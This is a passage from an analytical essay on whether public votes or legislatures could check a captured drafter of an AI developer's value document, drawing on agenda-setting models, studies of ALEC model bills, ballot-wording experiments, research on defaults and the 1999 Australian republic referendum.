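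Cameron and McCarty illustrate this with a Congress that does not know whether the president is moderate or extreme. The same reasoning applies to a drafter who is unsure what the electorate will accept. Suppose the reversion is still 1 and the drafter's ideal is still 9, but the median voter could be at either 4 or 2.5. A median voter at 4 will accept anything up to 7, while one at 2.5 will accept nothing above 4.

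Proposing 4 is safe but leaves the drafter five points short of their goal. Proposing 7 leaves the drafter two points short if it passes and eight points short if it fails. A drafter who wants the smallest average shortfall will propose 7 only if the more cautious electorate is less than 50% likely, and will otherwise propose 4. If the median voter is in fact at 4, the captured drafter who proposes 4 has made the same proposal an honest drafter would have.

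A bad reversion still helps the drafter here. If the reversion falls from 1 to 0, the safe proposal rises from 4 to 5, because even cautious voters will accept more. But the drafter also has more to lose from a failed vote, and will gamble only if the chance of a cautious electorate is below 37.5%.

Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden's *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) makes a stronger case that the public's veto limits the drafter. In its model, a proposer who is unsure of the other side's views can offer a menu of options. Under some conditions, he does best by offering everything between the status quo and his own ideal. This holds, for instance, if he thinks the other side's views are more likely to be near the status quo than near his own. On the scale of 0 to 10, the drafter would offer every text from 1 to 9, and a median voter at 4 could have 4, so fear of a veto would have removed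 most of the drafter's power.

But the proposer will offer a menu only if worried enough about a veto. Kartik and colleagues find that proposers offer less choice when they expect the other side to agree with them, and sometimes offer only the option they like best. The study also considers a single person with a veto, whereas an electorate would need some way of choosing among many texts.

It would be risky to rely on drafters not knowing what the public will accept, because developers can survey people before drafting. An honest drafter can use a survey like OpenAI's to find what to fix, but a captured drafter can use it to learn how much they can get past voters. The public can seek concessions by threatening to vote no. In a 1989 model by Steven Matthews, which Cameron and McCarty describe, a president who threatens a veto gets larger concessions, and the threat sometimes works even when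 it is a bluff. Campaigners could win concessions for an electorate in the same way if the drafter thought enough people would follow them.

So far the voters have been able to tell how far a draft is from what they want. Few people could do that with a long document whose effects depend on how a company uses it in training. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) studies voters in roughly this position. A proposer knows which policies are feasible and what each would do. He picks one, and a responder accepts or rejects it. She may be unable to judge the policy, so she has to ask why he picked it over the others he could have chosen.

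In the paper's main example, each feasible policy gives the proposer a random benefit that averages 1, and gives the responder 2 minus that benefit. A policy chosen at random would on average benefit both. But if the responder can never judge proposals, the proposer will pick his own favourite, and his expected benefit from the best of K policies is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. With three policies, this is about 1.83, so the responder still expects to gain about 0.17. With four, it is about 2.08, so she expects to lose and should reject whatever he proposes.

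Ali and colleagues then give the responder a one-in-four chance of being able to judge the proposal, and the proposer eight policies to choose from. Now 84% of the time the proposer offers a policy that benefits both sides, because he might get caught if he doesn't. But a responder who can't judge the proposal accepts it only about 17% of the time, so 34% of all proposals pass. Her suspicion keeps the proposer fairly honest, but it also leads her to reject many good proposals.

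Voters' suspicion both supports and weakens the case for ratification. It makes them hard to exploit, but they would also reject honest drafts much of the time and end up with the reversion. Ali and colleagues find that both sides can gain if the responder is more likely to understand the proposal, and they suggest that senators might have trusted the Treaty of Versailles more if Woodrow Wilson had involved them in designing it. A broad menu of options can also help, though a narrow one can make the responder even more suspicious. A developer that wanted an honest draft to pass would do well to let outside experts study the text and the training before the vote and report their findings to voters.

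### What would happen after a no vote on a value document?

In Oregon, state law set the reversion, meaning what would follow a no vote, and school officials could not change it. No developer has had to say what the reversion would be for its value document. Unlike those officials, a developer that held a binding vote would probably help decide the reversion.

The obvious choice of reversion is the last version the public approved. If people still like that version, it protects them well, because a captured drafter can't threaten them with something worse. If the median voter is at 4 and the drafter wants 9, a reversion of 3 holds the result to 5, and a reversion of 4 holds it to 4.

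Old versions get worse with age, though, as Oregon's frozen budgets did. OpenAI rewrote much of its Model Spec in 2026, and a text written for chatbots may offer little guidance for AI agents that work alone for days. Suppose voters approve a text at 3, where the median voter is, and the median later moves to 5. The old text is now two points too cautious, and a drafter who wants 9 can get 7. Frequent votes on small updates would keep the reversion closer to public opinion than rare votes on complete rewrites.

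Keeping the old version also suits a drafter who already likes it. If the approved text is at 6 and the public's preference moves from 6 to 4, a captured drafter can block the change by never proposing it. The drafter may give a good reason for waiting, but a public that can only say yes or no cannot test that reason. The public would need a way to force a vote, such as a petition.

The first vote would differ from later ones because there would be no approved version to go back to. If voters rejected the proposal, the developer would naturally fall back on the text it was already using, written by the same few people. If someone had captured those drafters earlier and moved that text to 9, a no vote would leave it at 9. Voters could block further changes in the wrong direction but could not undo the earlier ones. Anyone planning to influence the drafters would therefore do best to act before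 the first vote.

A second possibility is that the developer may use whatever text it likes after a no vote, which means the vote isn't binding. A drafter who wants 9 could propose 9, lose the vote, and use 9 anyway. The embarrassment of ignoring the public might restrain the developer, but a published consultation already provides that restraint.

The remaining option is to have no document until the public approves one. Romer and Rosenthal's work gives a reason to distrust this option, even though it sounds tough on developers. When they were writing, the US Congress was considering bills to review federal programmes from zero at least every five years, in order to eliminate wasteful ones. They warned that this could strengthen the agencies running programmes most people wanted to keep, because legislators would pass a bloated budget rather than have none. A law under which a value document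 lapsed unless voters renewed it would give drafters the same advantage.

It is also unclear what having no document would mean. A model trained without one would still have values, since staff would still choose the training data and decide which answers to reward, but the public would have no text to check those choices against. In practice the developer could do as it liked, and a captured drafter might prefer that to winning the vote.

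The law could instead stop the developer from releasing a new model until a text passed. The developer would then lose money after a no vote, which would give it a reason to propose something popular. How much this protected the public would depend on how badly people wanted the new model. People who relied on it for their work or medical advice might accept almost any text, while people who could easily do without it would be hard to pressure. This fits Romer and Rosenthal's main result, which applies even though "no new model" isn't a point on the scale from 0 to 10. If every voter likes one reversion less than another, the setter can get at least as much under the worse one.

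A better fallback for the first vote might be a text from an independent body, such as a citizens' panel. If that text were at 3.5, a drafter who wanted 9 could get only 4.5. But the people who wrote it would become targets for persuasion too. Talking them into an absurdly cautious text at 0 would let the drafter's proposal of 8 pass, even if they disagreed with the drafter.

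## Does the power to amend, as a legislature has, remove the drafter's advantage?

A legislature can usually change a draft before voting on it, often clause by clause, so its members don't have to accept a slanted text to avoid something worse. On the scale from 0 to 10, a captured drafter facing a reversion of 1 could win approval for 7 when the median voter wanted 4. If any legislator could move to replace 7 with 4, the change would pass with the support of everyone whose ideal point was below 5.5. No later amendment could beat 4. The drafter also couldn't keep a bad existing text in place by proposing nothing, because somebody else would propose a change.

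This argument works if opinion runs along one scale and people other than the drafter can make proposals. But a value document covers many issues, including honesty, refusals, political content and whose instructions take priority. A legislature can also vote dozens of times on a text while one person chooses every proposal. In those conditions, extra votes can help the drafter.

### Voters who look ahead and voters who don't

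Majority preferences can form a cycle, in which one majority prefers text A to text B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that when several issues are at stake, an agenda setter can use these cycles to lead voters to any outcome by putting proposals in the right order. The result assumes that voters pick the text they prefer at each vote without considering later votes. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended it to a very wide range of preferences. The sequence can even end at a text that every voter likes less than some alternative. In practice, an agenda setter may find such extreme outcomes hard to reach, since Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, found that it is much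 easier to move outcomes towards the centre of opinion than away from it.

Experienced legislators do look ahead. In 1984 Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed that an agenda setter facing such voters, if she has to fix her whole list of proposals in advance, can reach only texts that the starting text does not "cover". Text A covers text B if a majority prefers A to B and every text that would beat A would also beat B. Any text she can reach is therefore at most two majority votes away from the starting text. An early version of their work, *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981), concluded that how a body builds its agenda limits what majorities end up choosing.

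Farsighted voting offers less protection than it first seemed to. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) pointed out that the earlier theory covered only one special type of agenda. When the model allowed every type found in ordinary parliamentary practice, agendas had more influence on the outcome, even when voters looked ahead.

### How three votes can leave every voter worse off

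Legislative leaders can usually see how one vote goes before deciding what to propose next. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a sole proposer who can adapt in this way. A different team wrote *The Cherry-Picking Trap*.

Voting runs for a fixed number of rounds. In each round the proposer offers a text, and the voters choose between it and the current one. The winner becomes the current text for the next round, and the winner of the last round takes effect. Voters consider later rounds when they vote, but neither they nor the proposer can make binding promises about those rounds.

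The paper's main example has four possible texts. The proposer ranks them w, x, y, z, from best to worst. There are three voters, whom we can call Ana, Ben and Cleo:

- Ana ranks them z, w, x, y.
- Ben ranks them x, y, z, w.
- Cleo ranks them y, z, w, x.

Suppose the current text is z, the proposer's least favourite, and there are three rounds. She proposes y, then x, then w, and all three pass. The voters end up with w, although they all prefer z to w.

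To see why, we can start with the last round, where voters simply compare two texts. If the current text is z, only y can beat it, and y wins with the votes of Ben and Cleo. If the current text is y, the proposer offers x, which wins with the votes of Ana and Ben. If the current text is x, the proposer offers w, which wins with the votes of Ana and Cleo.

Now suppose two rounds remain. If the current text is y, the proposer can move to x and then to w. If it is z, she can move to y and then to x. So when the voters choose between y and z in the first round, they know y will lead to w and z will lead to x. Ana and Cleo both prefer w to x, so they vote for y.

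The same choice between w and x lies behind every vote:

| Round | Current text | Proposal | Final result if it passes | Final result if it fails | Who votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | y | w | x | Ana and Cleo |
| 2 | y | x | w | x | Ana and Cleo |
| 3 | x | w | w | x | Ana and Cleo |

In the first round, Ana votes to replace her favourite text with the one she likes least. Cleo does the same in the second round. Neither has made a mistake, because voting no would have led to x, which both like less than w.

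The voters cannot hold out for z by rejecting every offer. If z survives until the last round, the proposer will offer y, which Ben and Cleo both prefer to z. They would break any promise to reject it, and Ana knows this from the start. Since z cannot survive, Ana and Cleo take the better of the two results they can get.

A binding pact would solve the problem, and a disciplined political party might be able to enforce one. The published version of the paper, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), leaves open how much such voting blocs would weaken the proposer. The public, or a citizens' panel chosen by lottery, would find a pact harder to enforce than a party would.

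The proposer would have done worse with fewer rounds of voting. She could have got only y with one round, and only x with two. She could also have got no more than x if she had to fix her list of proposals in advance, as in Shepsle and Weingast's model.

The record of votes can be misleading too. The proposer could offer w in the first round, and Ana and Cleo would vote for it because rejecting it would lead to x. An outsider would see w beat z by two votes to one and might conclude that most voters preferred w to z.

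### When the proposer gets everything she wants

The example works because, for every text except the proposer's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority of voters prefer. Ali and colleagues call preferences with this property "manipulable". Here, the proposer can move from z to y, from y to x, and from x to w.

Their main theorem is that, given enough rounds, the proposer gets her favourite text from any starting point if and only if preferences are manipulable. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every pattern of behaviour in which each person does the best they can given what will follow. When the number of possible texts is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two of them, the number of rounds needed is one fewer than the number of texts, which is why three rounds were enough for four texts.

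If preferences are not manipulable, the proposer can get stuck. Suppose we change the voters' rankings so that a majority prefers x to both w and z. Starting from z, she would get x and could go no further, however many rounds she had. She might get w if she could commit to proposing the inferior y after a defeat. But the voters know she would propose x after a defeat, so they have no reason to accept w.

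Opinion on a single scale can't be manipulated unless the proposer already agrees with the median voter. A drafter who wants 9 and has reached 7 can't go further, because a median voter at 4 prefers 7 to anything higher. If only the drafter can make proposals, extra rounds help neither the drafter nor the voters, and the result is still 7 after twenty votes.

With three or more issues, the proposer can nearly always find another change that both she and a majority prefer. Ali and colleagues prove this for voters who each have an ideal text and prefer whatever is closest to it. For any text other than the proposer's favourite, some small changes would leave her about equally well off. With three issues, these changes form a plane, and the voters would like to move in different directions across it. Some majority will almost always gain from a small move in one of these directions. The proposer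 offers that move together with a slight shift towards her own ideal, so that she and the majority both gain. She can then start again from the new text, perhaps with a different majority.

With only two issues, the changes that leave her equally well off lie along a line, and voters on that line can be evenly balanced around the current text, so no small move attracts a majority. If the proposer's ideal lies outside the range of the voters' ideals, there is always some text at which she gets stuck.

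Having many issues weakens voters even when they largely agree. In the theorem, the voters' ideal texts can be close together and the proposer's far away, and she still gets arbitrarily close to her ideal if she has enough rounds. The proof's upper limit on the number of rounds is her total possible gain divided by the smallest gain she can count on at each step. When voters nearly agree, some of those gains will be tiny, so she may need a great many rounds. A legislature with time for five votes on a value document would be much safer from this strategy than one with time for five thousand.

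### Why bundling and deadlines help

A proposer facing one or two contested issues can gain by adding another. She can even add an issue that is already settled the way she wants, because reopening it gives her something to trade. Many parts of a value document could be used this way. A drafter who wanted looser rules on political persuasion might combine them with changes on privacy and medical advice, and look for a different majority at each vote.

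Money or special favours make this much faster. Suppose voters A, B and C have $1 each and the proposer wants all of it. She needs two votes, so she takes A's dollar and gives B and C a penny each. Next she takes B's dollar with the support of C and of A, who has nothing left and will accept a penny. A and B now have almost nothing, and for another penny each they help her take C's dollar.

Voters can't protect themselves from this by looking ahead, either. Ali and colleagues show that when there is something valuable to redistribute, the proposer needs only three rounds under any rule that requires a majority of two-thirds or less. By their formula, the proposer would need ten rounds if the rule required nine-tenths. Only a rule that gave some voter a veto would prevent the strategy. An AI developer might have favours to offer, such as looser rules for one profession or cheaper access for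 one region, so a supermajority requirement would be a weaker safeguard than it appears.

The proposer also benefits from a deadline. In the four-text example, voters who hold out for z fail because the last round is a take-it-or-leave-it vote. Daniel Diermeier and Pohan Fong (2011) and Vincent Anesi and Daniel Seidmann (2014) studied what happens when there is no last round. In Anesi and Seidmann's version, the process stops only when the proposer loses a vote or proposes to keep the current text.

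In that case, the proposer starting from z can get y but nothing better. Once the text is y, a majority will refuse to move to x, because they know she would go on from x to w, and they prefer y to w. Her freedom to keep making proposals now hurts her, since she can't promise to stop at x. Ali and colleagues show that, compared with a single vote, a proposer never does better with an endless process and never does worse with several rounds and a deadline.

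They suggest that a proposer may therefore create a crisis or tie the decision to something with a fixed date. For an AI developer, the obvious choice is the launch of its next model. If a legislature had to settle the value document before the launch, the drafters would know when the last vote was coming and could plan for it. Allowing any approved clause to be reopened later would weaken the deadline but make the document less stable for people who rely on it.

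### What the theorem assumes, and what it means by "open rule"

The theorem needs strong assumptions: one person makes every proposal, the number of rounds is finite, and, according to the slides for *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2023), everyone knows everyone else's preferences. A real drafter who misjudged the voters could lose a vote and waste a round, or get stuck with a text she had intended only as an intermediate step. Surveys would help a developer avoid such mistakes, but nobody knows how 500 legislators would rank every possible version of a long document.

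The drafter is also often a team. Ali and colleagues say they don't yet know what happens when a committee controls the agenda. The answer would matter for OpenAI, where dozens of people have written parts of the Model Spec. Someone who had won over some of them would still need the others to go along with a long, carefully ordered series of proposals.

According to the paper, the theorem also holds under "open-rule" bargaining, but this does not extend it to legislatures where other members can offer amendments. In the paper, "open-rule" means that in any round the proposer may ask the voters to adopt the current text and end the process. If they refuse, she can go on making proposals, but no one else can make any. In the US House of Representatives, by contrast, an open rule normally lets other members offer amendments.

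So the theorem applies to a legislature that votes repeatedly on one person's proposals, but it does not show that a legislature is powerless if any member can propose a rival text. Most real legislatures fall somewhere between these two cases. Members usually have a formal right to propose their own wording, but leaders control the timetable, and writing good alternatives takes time and expertise.

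### What legislatures do with other people's drafts

Studies of American state legislatures show how much that lack of time can matter. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings companies together with mostly Republican state legislators to write model bills, which its members then introduce in their own states. ALEC's senior director of policy has said that companies and outside lawyers write most of these bills. Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled that as a legislator he would bring ideas home from ALEC meetings, "disguise them a little bit", and say they were his own.

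*Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) compared a leaked ALEC list of 231 state enactments in 1995 with a survey of how each state's legislators spent their time. States passed more ALEC bills where legislators spent less of their time on policy and had fewer resources. The typical state passed three. The paper's model predicted about 14 in the state where legislators spent the least time on policy, and about two in the state where they spent the most.

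These are correlations from 49 states in a single year. Many of the legislators agreed with ALEC's aims, and the link with weak resources was strongest in conservative states, so they may have been saving time on bills they would have supported anyway. Even so, the results suggest that a right to amend is less useful to people who lack the resources to use it. A value document would be hard to amend because legislators would need to understand how the wording affects training, and the people who know most about that work for the developer.

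Later studies found the same practice on a large scale. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, in *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, estimated that between 1995 and 2013 state legislators derived 10,370 bills from nearly 1,000 leaked business proposals, and that 1,573 of them became law. A 2019 investigation of nearly a million bills by USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity found that at least 10,000 were copied almost entirely from model legislation over about eight years, and that more than 2,100 of those became law. The models came from industry, conservative and liberal groups, and others. Some, such as bills making it easier for members of the military to vote, had little to do with special interests.

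The newspapers' count is probably too low. *About this report*, their account of the method, explains that they counted only bills scoring at least 80 out of 100 for shared wording. They estimated that legislators had probably copied another 10,000 bills less closely, and the software could not detect a bill that borrowed an idea but not its wording. However, about four-fifths of the copied bills failed, so writing the text clearly didn't guarantee success. This doesn't prove that members recognized the drafters' influence, because most bills of any kind fail in state legislatures.

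Some sponsors did not know who had written the bills they supported. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania representative, had put his name to 72 copied bills, more than any other state legislator. Members there recruit co-sponsors with short memos that leave out the bill's text and its author, and Murt said he had no way of knowing where the bills came from. After the reporters showed him the list, he said he would reconsider his support for two of them. He only loosely fits the definition of a captured drafter, since he was the main sponsor of just one of the 72. But his case shows how legislators can advance someone else's draft without anyone persuading them of its contents.

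Careful opposition can stop a model bill. ALEC's Asbestos Transparency Act sounded like a measure to help consumers, but it made people with asbestos-related cancer seek money from a compensation trust before they could sue a company. Legislators introduced it in at least 32 states, and 12 adopted it. In Colorado, a lawyer who co-chaired an ALEC task force testified for the bill as an expert. The sponsor later said he hadn't known the lawyer also worked for the US Chamber of Commerce. A Democratic legislator questioned the lawyer about the technical language and called the bill "a gift to defendants". Colorado rejected the bill in 2017 and 2018.

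People who control the agenda inside a legislature also seem to have extra influence. Ali and colleagues cite work by Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler, who found that the chairs of congressional committees have disproportionate influence on policy. They also cite a 2018 study by Alexander Fouirnaies, which found that interest groups give more campaign money to legislators with authority over procedure. We would expect this if elite targeting works, because these legislators decide what others can vote on.

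### When legislators rewrite the draft

The European Union's legislature substantially changed the draft of its AI Act. The European Commission has a near-monopoly on proposing EU laws, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can amend its proposals. The Commission's draft of April 2021 regulated AI mainly by use, such as in hiring or policing, and had no rules for general-purpose AI models. The final law of 2024 has a chapter on these models, which includes duties to assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable ones. The code of practice discussed earlier exists because of that chapter.

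ChatGPT came out between the first draft and the final law, so the change was partly a response to events rather than a correction of a slanted text. It still shows that people other than the drafter can add a subject the drafter left out, which they can't do in a yes-or-no vote. To do this, they need the right to propose new text and enough staff and time to write it.

The process also gave lobbyists new people to persuade. In late 2023, after lobbying by AI companies, the governments of France, Germany and Italy pushed for lighter rules on the underlying models. A small group of negotiators from the Parliament and the Council then settled the final compromise in closed talks, with the Commission taking part. The full Parliament approved the deal in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, but by then members could no longer easily change it. The power to amend had moved influence away from the Commission's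 drafters, but much of it had gone to another small group, the negotiators.

Legislators outside the leadership can win more changes when leaders need their votes. *"The best system is to have one party govern and the other party watch"* (2023) studied US House bills on which majority-party leaders had counted votes beforehand, usually a sign that they were worried about losing. On these bills, more of the minority party's amendments failed, but amendments also passed more often against the wishes of most of the majority party. The paper interprets this as the minority using its votes to bargain for a say in the agenda. A drafter who expected to win easily would have less reason to let opponents propose amendments.

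### Would rival drafts help?

The most direct remedy for a drafting monopoly is to let other people submit complete drafts. In the earlier example, a captured drafter without competition could get 7 ratified. If an independent group proposes a draft at 5 and voters choose between the two, the captured drafter loses unless its draft is closer than 5 to the median voter's 4. Even an imperfect rival draft helps, and voters no longer have to compare the captured draft with a terrible reversion.

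Competition should also help when the text covers many issues. *Covering, Dominance, and Institution-Free Properties of Social Choice* (1986), by McKelvey, shows that two candidates competing for a large electorate will choose positions within the "uncovered set", the texts that no other text covers. That range is usually narrower than the one open to Shepsle and Weingast's agenda setter, who has to avoid only the texts that the starting text covers. Competition should push two drafters who badly wanted to win towards the narrower range. But a captured drafter may care more about the content than about winning, and a persuader who captured both drafters would leave the public choosing between two slanted texts. The scheme described earlier, in which a council picks three constitutions from a large pool, would make it harder to slant every option, if the council itself were honest.

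The rules for making proposals strongly affect who has the advantage. In *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting*, Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo studied people who take turns making proposals, each of which can replace everything passed before. When there are benefits to hand out and enough people get a turn, the last proposer is effectively a dictator. Under different rules, Ali, Bernheim and Fan found in *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining* that the first proposer takes all the gains if legislators can rule out enough of the possible next proposers one round in advance.

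A legislature that invited rival value documents should therefore avoid letting the developer submit a revised draft last. It could ask for all drafts by the same date, publish them together, and choose the order of any later amendments by lot shortly before each vote. It would also need to pay for expert help. A rival group without access to the developer's training methods might write a text that sounded better than the developer's but didn't work as well, and legislators would have trouble telling.

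### Would it help to vote on one subject at a time?

A drafter gains power by bundling issues, so another remedy is to separate them. Shepsle (1979) considered this answer to McKelvey's cycles in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*. If legislators vote on one issue at a time, and each legislator's view on one issue doesn't depend on the others, every issue has its own median voter. Amendments confined to that issue will then move the text to that voter's position, and the drafter can't build a new majority by trading one issue for another.

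The power to amend removes the drafter's advantage only if other people can propose the amendments. If the drafter still makes every proposal, each issue becomes a separate take-it-or-leave-it vote. With separate votes, the drafter could no longer get 9 on honesty, privacy and political content, but could still get 7 on each.

Many questions in a value document also depend on each other. A legislator might let a model discuss dangerous chemistry in detail only if the model also had to check who was asking. If legislators voted on the two separately, they could pass the detailed answers and reject the checks, a combination that hardly anyone wanted. Somebody also has to decide what counts as one subject, and a captured drafter given that job could put a popular safeguard in the same clause as an unpopular exception and call them both "user safety".

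A final vote on the assembled text, against the current version and any rival drafts, would catch some of these mistakes. Bell and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to hold this vote, because people saw clear differences between whole documents that they had missed when rating single principles. Legislators would need the power to send the text back for changes at that point, with no launch date forcing them to accept it.

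## How much do wording, defaults and the choice of options affect what the public approves?

The voting models discussed so far assume that voters' preferences stay the same however a proposal is presented. In practice, a drafter may also choose the words that describe the draft, the default that applies unless somebody changes it, and the alternatives that reach the ballot. Wording matters most when nobody campaigns against the proposal. Most of the evidence that defaults have strong effects comes from private choices rather than public votes. Leaving out an option can decide a vote even when everyone knows it was left out.

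### Wording

Few voters read the laws they vote on. When researchers gave survey participants a link to a measure's full text, directly below its summary, only 6% clicked on it. Most people judge a measure by its title and summary, so whoever writes those can influence which consequences voters think of.

California's Proposition 58 shows how much wording can matter. In 1998, 61% of the state's voters backed Proposition 227, which made schools move most children who were learning English into English-only classes after a year. Proposition 58, which repealed that rule, passed in 2016 by 74% to 26%. *Politics and the English Language in California* (Citrin, Levy and Wong) found that opinion on teaching in English had changed much less than the votes suggested.

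The official ballot label began with the words "English Proficiency" and said that schools would still have to make sure pupils learned English. It mentioned dual-language programmes but not the repeal. In September 2016 the researchers randomly showed registered voters either this label or a description that mentioned the repeal. Support was 68% with the label and 30% with the description. When the description also included an argument from each side, support was 38%. In an October poll, support was 46% with the description and arguments and 69% with the label. About 70% of both white and Latino voters supported the measure when they saw the label, but the groups differed when they saw the description without arguments in September, with 25% of white voters and 41% of Latino voters in support.

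These gaps don't show how a biased label compares with a neutral one, because the researchers' description had its own emphasis. They wrote that pupils could take some classes in their native language throughout high school, which few Californians wanted. Citrin and colleagues think the measure might have narrowly passed even if voters had understood it. But the official label and the description were both accurate, so a rule against false statements would not have solved the problem.

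A title alone can have a smaller effect that could still decide a close vote. The Journalist's Resource describes an experiment by Hastings and Cann, who asked people to vote on a measure against same-sex marriage under one of two titles. About 39% voted for it when it was titled "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry", and slightly more than 50% when it was titled "Protect Marriage".

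Survey participants usually see a measure without the campaign that would surround it in an election. A mistake in Fresno County, California, made it possible to test the effect of wording in a real election. Courts had ordered changes to the wording of two propositions before the 2010 election, but the county used the old wording. *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior* (Binder, Childers and Johnson, 2015) found that wording affected the vote on Proposition 22, a little-noticed measure about dividing tax revenue between state and local government. It found no statistically significant effect on Proposition 23, a heavily contested attempt to overturn the state's global-warming law.

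Two measures in one county can't show how much campaigning it takes to offset a slanted title, but survey experiments also find that a measure's wording affects people much less when they learn which interest groups support or oppose it. Endorsements help people work out where they stand without studying the text. Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins found in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy* that Californians who could recall endorsements for or against Proposition 7 voted much like people who could recall basic facts about it.

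Voters on Proposition 58 had little help of this kind. Supporters raised about $5.7 million and opponents raised nothing, and all the major interest groups and newspapers backed the measure. A voter who disliked bilingual education would have had trouble finding a familiar organisation that agreed.

Wording could matter a great deal where a value document sets an order of priorities. Suppose a rule places the developer's instructions above the user's. A ballot summary could describe the rule as "protects the public from misuse" or as "lets the company overrule you". Both descriptions could be accurate, but the rule would probably get a different number of votes under each.

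### Defaults

A default is the option people get if they don't choose. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, discuss three reasons people keep a default. Changing it takes effort. People may also treat the default as advice from whoever set it. Finally, they may see it as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss, and people tend to mind a loss more than they would enjoy an equal gain.

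A meta-analysis of 58 sets of results compared people who had to opt out with people who had to opt in. Making an option the default increased its uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points in studies of yes-or-no choices. The results varied widely, with 46 clearly positive, ten unclear and two clearly negative. Defaults worked better when people took them as advice or as the status quo.

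Published studies may exaggerate these effects, because journals are more likely to accept striking results. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, though they advised caution because the results varied so much. Later researchers were more sceptical. They re-examined 447 effects of "nudges" that *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) had collected. Nudges are changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option available.

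In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) lowered the estimated average effect of nudges from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, they lowered it from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when they used only the most precise result from each study. They called the evidence for this group undecided. In an evenly divided population, an effect of 0.12 would shift the result by about six percentage points and 0.23 by about eleven, but the plausible range runs from zero to more than 20.

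Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that corrections like this one assume the true effects are spread evenly around their average. Under that assumption, an average near zero implies that researchers found many negative effects and never published them. But the same data could come from many weak nudges and a few strong ones. In the model that Maier and colleagues used, the effects in the expected direction still average 0.26. That figure should be read with caution, because an average of only the positive effects has to be positive. It supports the view that some nudges work, but a drafter couldn't use it to predict what a particular default would do.

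Time also seems to weaken defaults. In four experiments, *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) found that defaults gave an option little or no advantage when people took longer to decide. People can undo a default's effects later, too. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues) found that automatic enrolment in nine American workplace pension plans raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income, partly because many employees withdrew their money when they changed jobs.

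It is hard to say how much of this applies to a public vote. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) notes that researchers know comparatively little about how individual biases affect collective decisions. Effort should matter much less, since voting yes is as easy as voting no. People might still take the draft as advice, but their attachment to the status quo would often count against a new text. Research on ballot order also suggests caution, since across 242 California propositions from 1958 to 2014, a measure's position on the ballot had no robust effect on approval after allowing for earlier polls.

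A vote also makes the effect of any bias all or nothing. A six-point advantage would pass a draft that otherwise had 46% support, but not one with 30%.

A draft may influence a deliberating group more directly, by giving it a starting point. *Anchored Sequential Deliberation* (2026) models a series of two-person discussions in which each pair sees the current outcome and tends to stay close to it. The model assumes this tendency, so it isn't evidence of how strong it would be in a real citizens' panel. Even so, one precaution would be to let a panel discuss the problem before it sees the developer's text.

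The obvious defaults in a value document are the rules for what a model does when it has no instructions, such as whether it volunteers an opinion on a moral question. Voters might accept such a rule easily because users can ask for something different. But many users never will, so the drafter's choice could shape millions of conversations after the vote, even if the default had no effect on the vote.

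Drafters don't always notice the power of defaults. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Power of Doing Nothing* describes a game in which one player wanted another to pick a particular option and could choose the default. The researchers had expected players to use the default to their advantage, but many didn't. A persuader who understood defaults could point out the opportunity to a drafter who had missed it.

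### Options

The political scientist William Riker coined the word "heresthetic" for the art of winning by arranging the choice so that people side with you without changing their minds. One method is to control which options people vote on. Another is to raise a new issue that splits the opposing majority.

Suppose a developer can change its value document whenever it likes, and 65 out of 100 voters want an outside check on this. Of those, 40 prefer a citizens' panel and 25 a board of experts. The other 35 voters want no change. Public pressure forces a vote, and the drafter, who also wants no change, offers only the expert board. Some supporters of a citizens' panel accept the board as better than nothing, but the other 18 would rather have no check than one run by experts.

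| First choice | Voters | Vote yes to an expert board | Vote no |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Expert board | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Citizens' panel | 40 | 22 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 47 | 53 |

The status quo wins, even though almost two-thirds of voters wanted to change it. If the drafter had offered the citizens' panel instead, and 15 of the 25 voters who preferred an expert board had accepted it, the proposal would have passed by 55 to 45. In the setter model, a drafter who likes the status quo proposes nothing, but here the drafter has to propose something and protects the status quo by choosing a proposal that will lose.

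Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic followed a similar pattern. The proposal would have replaced the Queen and her representative, the Governor-General, with a president appointed by a two-thirds majority of Parliament. It lost by 54.9% to 45.1% and failed in every state, although polls in the 1990s had regularly found about twice as many people for a republic as against it.

Higley and McAllister (2002), in *Elite division and voter confusion*, used a survey taken just after the vote to see what people had wanted:

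| First choice | All voters | Yes voters | No voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| President elected by the people | 55% | 60% | 49% |
| President appointed by Parliament | 21% | 39% | 3% |
| Keep the Queen and Governor-General | 24% | 1% | 48% |

The most popular option, a republic with an elected president, was not on the ballot. About three-quarters of those surveyed preferred some kind of republic. Almost half of the No voters wanted one with an elected president, and this group made up 22% of the electorate, enough to decide the result.

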